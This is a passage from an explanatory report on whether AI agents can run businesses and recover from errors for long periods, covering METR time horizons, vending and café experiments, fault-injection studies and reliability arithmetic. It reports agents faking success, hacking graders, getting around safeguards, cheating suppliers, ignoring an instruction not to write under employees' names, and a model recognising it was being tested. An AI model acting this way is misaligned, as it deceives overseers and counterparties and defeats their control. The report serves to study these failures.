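METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and fitted a single flexible curve for all the models that converts human time into difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models than shorter ones. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less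 than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold. On tasks kept out of the fitting, Nguyen and Fithian's approach predicted success better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures they used.

METR had largely anticipated the criticism. In its January list, it said that a flexible curve would be better, but that it had too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters and wanted a method people could easily understand. It had tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, without success. Nguyen and Fithian think their curve worked because all the models shared it.

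Their result does not challenge the exponential growth, because the fitting does not use release dates. The best models had passed the flat stretch by early 2025, so it can't explain the rise from one hour to a working week. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated ability instead of their horizons, and after rescaling, the points fell almost exactly where METR's did. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

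The result matters more for predictions, because Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours and they see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levels off again for tasks that take between a week and a year, horizons could rise sharply without agents becoming much more capable. If it rises faster in that range, horizons could stall even as agents keep improving.

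### From a working week to a working year

Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, would require a fiftyfold increase, or $\log_2 50 \approx 5.64$ doublings. That would take about 20 months, until the summer of 2028, if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and about 39 months, until early 2030, if it doubled every seven months.

The starting point matters less than the pace. If the 40-hour figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. Nearer milestones also depend less on the pace. METR's original trend line reached a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, so agents would reach it in early 2028 even at the slower pace.

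Both calculations assume that growth stays exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of the trend to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The models describe the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. One reason to expect a slowdown is that companies have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, and that share can't rise forever. Some observers therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time in the November update shows no slowdown so far.

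Growth may also speed up. An AI system that could do anything a person can, given enough time, would have no upper limit on its horizon, so at some point each doubling should take less time than the last. The METR author thinks this is a good argument but says there is little data on how quickly the effect would set in. He notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the one number that represents this effect can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

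It is also unclear what a horizon of 2,000 hours would mean. All of METR's tasks up to January 2026 were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others. The METR author says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who has regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone, because none of the tasks involved going back and forth with a person.

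Running the recipe site for a year would not count as a 2,000-hour task under METR's definition, because most of the work is short jobs, such as paying a bill or answering a complaint, that different people could do separately. An agent with a much shorter horizon might therefore manage the site if it kept the jobs consistent with one another. An agent with a 2,000-hour horizon could still fail if small errors in its records built up from one job to the next.

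## Staying on course when running for weeks

An operation such as the recipe site has no set end, unlike a hard task, which is over once the agent hands in the result. The agent has to keep doing small jobs correctly for months while its history outgrows the context window.

### When a run outlasts the context window

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Like METR in 2023, they dropped the oldest messages, so the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each step. Other scaffolds have the model summarise the older material and continue from the summary. Both methods lose details, so the agent needs somewhere to save information for later. Backlund and Petersson's agent had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that it could search by meaning.

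Repeated summaries gradually lose information. If each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a particular fact, such as where the recipe site's backups are, the chance that the fact survives 100 summaries in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A note in a file avoids this if the agent wrote it correctly and looks for it at the right moment.

Agents have failed at each of these. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary at the end of every simulated day but never read one. An agent that runs a café in Stockholm ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café project, suspects that the limited context window is the cause. She says the agent "completely forgets" past orders once they leave the window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

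A wrong note can do more damage than a missing one, because the agent may have no other record to check it against. In spring 2025, an agent running a small shop in Anthropic's office spent a night and a morning claiming to be human. Anthropic found that the agent's notes then described a meeting with the company's security staff, who had supposedly said that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, but the agent repeated the story to employees and went back to work. That false note happened to be harmless, but if the recipe agent wrote "old host cancelled" when it had only asked for the cancellation, it might later treat a legitimate bill as fraud.

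A full context window doesn't explain every breakdown. For nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the day the window filled up with the day the machine stopped selling, and found almost no correlation (0.17). On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. They concluded that growing input could not be the whole cause. The result is weaker evidence about forgetting, because the scaffold starts dropping messages only once the window is full, and the lost information might cause a breakdown weeks later. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

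### A year with a simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents businesses to run, and they built Vending-Bench to measure steadiness separately from skill at difficult tasks. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers on the web, orders by email, sets prices, and tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the season and the weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. No person helps, though an automatic message tells the agent to continue whenever it doesn't use a tool.

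Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original tests, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. It also makes conditions harder. Epoch AI's short description of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent has a 69,000-token context, which the scaffold trims automatically, and tools for notes and reminders. The table combines the leaderboard with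 results for three models that Andon Labs added in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

These amounts are not comparable with those from the original version, but the spread between runs seems to have narrowed a great deal. Even if the margins are standard errors, which would mean individual runs vary by more than twice the margins, a typical GPT-6 Astra run is far from bankruptcy. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as a typical GPT-6 Astra run.

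Newer models don't always do better. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5 and that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and reasonably doubted that its trading partners were real. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It is hard to tell how much its suspicion contributed to its low balance, but a model that thinks it is being tested may run a real business differently, for better or worse.

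### Businesses with real customers

The office shop was part of Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop, which consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler. The shop lost money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) adds that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

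Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a display of what each item had cost, and a web browser. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still approved every purchase, delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad agreements, so a positive weekly margin doesn't mean the shop could have paid for its own labour and computing. A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went worse. Futurism reports that the agent there started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

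The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, is a looser experiment. Agents built on models from several companies each get a computer, share a group chat and work towards a goal that Sage sets. The first four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in roughly a month, while viewers advised them in the chat. Sage ran the agents for a few hours a day and paid for the models, so they did not have to cover their own costs or keep anything running overnight.

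Andon Labs' café was closer to an ordinary business. The company signed a lease in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts sales in the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or more than $4,000.

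Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that by June only 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained, a loss of almost 94% in under three months. Early losses are hard to interpret on their own because setting up a café is expensive, but the number of customers also seems to have fallen. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported 50 to 80 curious customers a day soon after the opening. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. An independent café in that position would probably have closed, so Andon Labs has presumably been covering the difference.

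People did more than serve coffee. Andon Labs formally employed the staff, and a woman from the company who lives nearby handled the register and technical problems, though she rarely came in. Hanna Petersson told reporters that Andon Labs would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor wages.

The company runs a shop in San Francisco on similar terms, with an agent called Luna, $100,000 and a three-year lease. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes press reports from September that $60,000 remained and that revenue was far below the cost of the model. A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist.

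### Which failures have become rarer

The clearest improvement is in goal drift, in which an agent stops pursuing its goal or gradually takes up a different one. In one early Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new site, when the actual problem was that it hadn't worked out how to fill the machine. In another, it declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. During Project Vend's later phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a second agent as its chief executive, and staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which may be why neither brought the conversation back to business. Firmer prompts eventually stopped these exchanges. The leading models can now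 end a simulated year with $15,000, which an agent that gave up early could not do, so they must now abandon their goals rarely, at least in simulation.

False beliefs about past events caused many of the early collapses. They often began with something small, such as an expected delivery date in a supplier's email. On the morning of that day, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to load them. The helper reported an error because the delivery came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents usually investigated a crisis that didn't exist, and few recovered. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In the office shop, Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

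Accounts of the 2026 businesses describe agents forgetting events more often than inventing them. Mona, for example, placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. This mistake is less serious than reporting a crime that never happened, and a list of open orders in the agent's context would probably prevent most of it.

It is harder to judge whether agents have become better at refusing bad deals. Claudius offered a 25% staff discount even though almost all its customers were staff. It agreed that this made little sense, but was offering discounts again within days. It also sold tungsten cubes below cost. After Anthropic added the chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic also notes that employees had grown tired of pressing for bargains, which explains part of the improvement. The agents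 were still ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal.

In simulation, the newest models are evidently less eager to please than Claudius was, and have moved towards the opposite fault of cheating suppliers. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Such conduct probably would not help a real business survive, because a supplier who found out could refuse the next order or sue.

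Neglect of routine checks has changed least. Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times in the first weeks and had to buy emergency supplies at higher prices. It also took a booking for a 150-person event and didn't tell the staff. Andon Labs later moved the café to GPT-5.5, and Nextgov/FCW reported that Mona then checked the stock down to the last box. But when the reporter visited, most of the menu was unavailable, and Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns.

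Luna had written an attendance policy for the San Francisco shop and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts while Luna issued warnings and arranged training. Nothing prompted Luna to look for the policy until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna recommended dismissal only after that search, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

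Scaffolds can help with this. One of the most effective changes in Project Vend was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A reminder to compare timesheets with the attendance policy every Monday would be just as easy to add, but somebody still has to think of each check.

### Better agents or forgiving partners

Anthropic thinks that many of Claudius's mistakes came from poor prompts and missing tools, and that more capable models would avoid others. The later phase supports this, because the shop improved even though nobody had trained a model specifically to run one. Developers could also use reinforcement learning in a simulated business, with the final bank balance as a reward for sound decisions over a whole year of trading. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, went further in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying he expects companies with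 no human staff to undercut existing ones.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that people dealt with the agents' mistakes. When a delivery came to the café at five in the morning, a barista came in on his day off. Luna's clerk sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back room, because obeying would leave the shop floor unattended. Andon Labs told Mona to stop writing to the licensing authorities under an employee's name, but Mona did it again under another employee's name, and the company had to deal with that too. Because people stepped in, the record doesn't show whether such mistakes would have caused the business to fail. An agent on its own would have faced the consequences, and one revoked licence or unpaid deposit can end a business that is otherwise running well.

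The trials were also demanding in some ways. Anthropic's employees tried harder to trick Claudius than most customers would, and cafés and gift shops depend on physical work that the recipe site would not need. No human manager ran the same café for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to Mona and how much to a shortage of customers. The models in these businesses were also weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

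Profit is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent can stay on course. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, makes a related point about simulations, where it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed. For real businesses, a more useful measure would be how many times a month a person stepped in to prevent something the agent could not have survived. A steady fall in that number from one model to the next would be good evidence that the remaining gap is an engineering problem. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its agents still needed "a great deal of human support", but did not give a count. Andon Labs has since begun to offer outsiders Pion, the system behind its own businesses, and every company that uses it could record these interventions.

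## Getting stuck, repeating mistakes and recovering

When people stepped in at the café and the shops, they were often fixing something the agent had missed or misunderstood. An autonomous agent has to fix these mistakes itself.

### Four steps and one failed backup

To recover from a problem, an agent has to notice that something went wrong, find the cause, choose a different action and check that it worked. Suppose the agent on the recipe site moved to a cheaper host in March, and one night in April its log reads:

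```
02:00  start nightly backup
02:01  backup finished, 0 files copied
```

The backup program is still looking in the folder where the old host kept the site's files. It didn't crash, and its message contains the word "finished". If the agent overlooks the zero in that message, it will falsely record "backup done" in its notes. If it sees the zero but gets the cause wrong, it may decide the backup disk is full and delete last month's backups to make room. An agent that can't think of a different action may run the same command twenty times, or give up after one attempt and go back to answering email. An agent that corrects the folder can still fail at the last step if it reads "212 files copied" and doesn't open the archive, which is missing the customer database.

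*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same kinds of failure in command-line coding agents. The study examined logs of 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model drafted an account of where each run went wrong, and two people checked it. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder, and the command failed without printing anything. GPT-5 assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message came 21 steps later, when it tried to save the work. In another run, a Gemini agent read a message saying that `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and created one somewhere else.

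Zhao and colleagues also recorded what each agent mostly did after the point from which it never recovered. In 24% of the failed runs it kept repairing the wrong problem, in 15% it repeated the same approach, and in 18% it soon gave up. In 28% it ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, and in the other 15% it claimed success on made-up evidence. Repairing the wrong problem took up the most steps, 39% of all those that agents took after that point.

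Of the 610 successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered, typically within five steps. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and responded in time in only 37% of the failed runs. The annotators read each run to the end before labelling it, so hindsight may have increased this difference.

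### Why agents repeat themselves

A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text already in its context. After an agent fails at a command five times, the failed attempts make up much of its recent context, so a sixth is likely to follow.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied a closely related effect with a task simple enough to rule out most other explanations. The researchers gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, the new total is 28. The model doesn't need to plan, because the researchers supply each word, and it doesn't need outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in its context. Any mistake must come from carrying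 out the steps.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model in this test, which had 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

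The decline in accuracy might have come from the longer context or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so length alone did little harm. But accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

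Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes. In "thinking" mode, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The models' context also leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may work out each new turn independently.

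Other remedies were less convincing. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the checking filled up the context and the models made mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns helped a lot, but this task needs only the latest total from earlier turns. On the recipe site, deleting the record of a failed payment might leave the agent unaware that it had already tried that card, so removing failures from the context can lead to repetition just as keeping them can.

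Adding numbers is very different from running a server, and the experiment measured new mistakes rather than repeated commands. To study something closer to real work, Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is rough because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it doesn't know what else to do.

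### Loops have become rarer

One agent in METR's 2023 evaluation often got stuck in loops. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* has the clearest early evidence of change. METR staff categorized 31 failed runs from an agent built on a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from an agent built on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
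| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop from 12 to 2 is large even for such small samples, but the change of model may not explain all of it. METR ran o1 in a different scaffold, which had the model propose several commands and score them before running one. The rise in abandoned tasks is also hard to interpret. METR's category includes agents that submitted an answer without checking it, and the tasks o1 failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed, because o1 had solved more of the easy ones.

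By 2026, even fairly modest models rarely got stuck repeating an identical tool call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) disrupted the tools of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. After a disruption, agents made exactly the same call three or more times in a row in fewer than 2% of trials. They called the same tool three or more times in a row in 12% to 22% of trials, but they usually changed something in the call.

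More capable agents also seem to fail later in a task. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined failed attempts to fix software. A small model, Qwen3-8B, most often failed because it didn't find the relevant code. Five stronger models found the code but changed it poorly in 53% to 72% of their failures.

### Errors with and without a message

Kraishan's experiment used fault injection, in which researchers deliberately break a tool at a known point and watch what the agent does next. The experiment included 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In some trials the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others it returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

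Agents reacted to 91% of the explicit errors but only 59% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly, so they may have flagged some of the silent errors by chance. Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to spot, and Kraishan did not test people on the same tasks.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four models on 30 tasks with real files and databases, introduced nine kinds of fault, and checked the agents' final answers. Across 2,100 runs, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for a small Llama model to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct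 $48,750.

When agents were denied access to a file, they admitted failure 78% of the time and gave a false answer 15% of the time. When a tool returned only part of the data, false answers rose to 38%. Kaynar and colleagues then kept the point of failure the same and changed only the response the agent received. Agents gave false answers in 35% of runs with misleading partial data and in 16% of runs with a plain refusal. False answers were most common among agents that had retried a failing call once or not at all, and most did not follow a long series of attempts.

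When an agent gets a clear error message, a capable model can sometimes fix the problem instead of only reporting it. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing a file's access permissions. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on locked files rose from 10% to 82%, while the small Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4%.

The models in these two studies were mostly small or at least a year old. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones, including GPT-5.5, on 400 tasks built from simulated tools. The table shows results for three models when a fault affected only the first call to a tool, so the agent could recover by calling it again. The second figure in each cell is for a prompt that warned the agent about tool failures.

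| Model | No fault | Explicit error | Plausible wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% → 55.5% | 36.5% → 44.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% → 68.8% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 6.8% → 43.3% |

Without the warning, a silent fault ruined almost every task, and the two stronger models did no better than MiniMax. The warning improved the stronger models' results a great deal, but not MiniMax's. This suggests that the stronger models could often have caught the bad data but didn't check for it unless warned.

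Warnings worked less well in other studies. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result, which made no measurable difference to two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data. False answers fell somewhat overall but not when the data was incomplete, presumably because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing. Telling an agent that its tools may fail is probably more useful than telling it to be careful or honest, though the difference could also come from the stronger models Zhu and colleagues tested.

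The evidence on reasoning conflicts in a similar way. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before they acted, false answers rose from 17% to 26% of runs. But Kraishan found that the share of faults that models reacted to was 9 percentage points lower for reasoning models than for ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, but recovered no more often. Their lower reaction rate may be due to Kraishan's measure, which counted only what an agent said after the fault. A model that noticed a problem and worked around it without saying so would have been counted as missing it.

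Explicit errors still cause trouble when they are frequent. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) made tool calls fail at random, with an error code or a delay, at rates of up to 60%. The three models tested still completed about as many tasks at least once in three tries, but the share they completed on all three tries fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, falling from 71% to 57%.

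### Faking the result

An agent that can't solve a problem may try to make it look solved. Zhao and colleagues found faked success in 26% of failed runs, including those where it was not the agent's main behaviour. In 84% of these cases, the faking started at or after the point from which the agent never recovered, so it seems to be a response to being stuck. The false revenue figure is different because the agent may well have believed it.

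METR saw similar behaviour in the internal models it studied for its Frontier Risk Report. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Some hacked the test meant to grade them. Reinforcement learning can encourage this, since a faked result that gets past the grader also earns a high score.

Faking can make agents seem to have improved more than they have, as can the false successes in METR's time-horizon runs. A run that would have ended in an obvious loop in 2023 might now end with the agent confidently and falsely reporting that the work is done.

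Faking a result usually doesn't help an agent that is on its own. If the recipe agent makes up a payment confirmation, the host will still switch off the server. But overstepping limits can get an agent past an obstacle, which is in a sense a recovery. METR's examples include getting around safeguards and using resources that the agent was not supposed to have. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, though the same willingness to break rules could help an agent keep running after a host had closed its account.

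### Two readings of the evidence

The evaluators' results suggest that training has mostly solved looping. Repeated failed actions went from the most common failure in METR's GPT-4 sample to one of the rarest in its o1 sample, and Kraishan's agents almost never made identical calls. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did not pick up errors from their own history, which may explain the improvement. This is consistent with an engineering gap, despite the doubts METR's evaluators had about looping in 2023.

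Sceptics can accept all of this and reply that agents recover when the environment signals an error, but often fail when it doesn't. The fault-injection studies support this view. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for such tests, also found across five agent setups that silent faults in data were a bigger weakness than crashes. Training may have contributed to this imbalance, because a coding agent in training sees many error messages and probably far fewer results that are wrong but look fine.

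These readings are compatible because they are mostly about different steps. Agents have become much better at choosing a different action once they know about a problem, but they are still poor at noticing one without an explicit signal. However, *Claw-Eval* found that frequent explicit errors also made agents less consistent, which is a reason not to overstate the sceptics' version.

It is less clear whether agents' weakness at noticing faults is a deep limitation. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the ability to cope with faults improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than the ability to do the same tasks when nothing breaks. They conclude that neither larger models nor better prompts solve the problem. But in their own results, adding a warning to the prompt raised Gemini's success with silent faults more than sixfold, so the limitation is at least partly an engineering gap. Even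 with the warning, Gemini scored far lower than it did without faults.

Software that checks an agent's work has also helped, but least with partial data, where agents need it most. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, which combined a stronger model with a program that compared the agent's final figures with its tools' output. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56% of runs, and false ones fell from 17% to 11%. With partial data, false answers fell only from 38% to 32%. The monitor started only after an error message, and most of these runs produced none. An answer like the $32,000 revenue figure would also have passed the comparison, because the agent had added up real rows correctly.

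Better models may do more of this checking unprompted. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents and found that agents that gathered more information before making changes, and tested more afterwards, succeeded more often. The model mattered more than the scaffold. None of the fault-injection studies included GPT-6 Astra or followed one company's best models over several generations, so they can't show how quickly the weakness is shrinking.

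A recipe site would produce both obvious and hidden faults. An expired payment card or a full disk triggers an error message, and current agents have a good chance of dealing with the problem. An empty backup causes no trouble until a disk fails, so the agent might not discover it until it tried to restore the site.

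## How reliable agents would have to be to sustain themselves

The recipe agent's backups would probably be fine on most nights, but when an agent runs indefinitely, even rare failures have time to happen. Its survival depends on how often failures happen, whether it can undo them, and whether all its copies fail in the same way.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the job. If the failures are independent, the agent finishes the job with probability $p^n$. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time.

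Running a business takes far more than 100 steps. If the recipe agent takes 20 actions a day, it takes 7,300 a year. To have a 50% chance of getting through the year without a ruinous mistake, it would need a success rate of $0.5^{1/7300}$ per action, or about 99.99%. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of agents that pay for their own operation, calls reliability over long runs a central technical bottleneck, because small early errors can spread through later steps.

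### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's time horizons. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. In other words, its hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment if it hasn't failed yet, is constant. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% time horizon $T_{50}$ acts as a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

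$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Setting $S(t)$ equal to some other success rate $p$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at that rate:

$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is $0.223/0.693$, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is $0.01005/0.693$, or about 1/70, of it. After that, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that each nine would take about two more years if horizons doubled every seven months. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November results, each would take about one year.

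The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took that as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, but Ord pointed out that averaging people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

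For GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was about 25 minutes. The table compares the half-life model with METR's curve and a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task.

| Prediction for GPT-5 | Half-life model | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 21 minutes |
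| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 9% | 26% | 23% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 0.0005% | 9% | 2% |

All three curves agree at 137 minutes, but the half-life model predicts higher success rates on short tasks and lower ones on long tasks than the other two do. The mismatch also appears in AI models other than GPT-5. METR's original paper, in the version titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

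The 99% row matters most for an agent operating on its own, but it is the least certain because METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure it.

### Do agents get safer as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that his constant hazard was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

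Here $\lambda$ sets the overall time scale and $k$ describes how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer time scales but about the same $k$.

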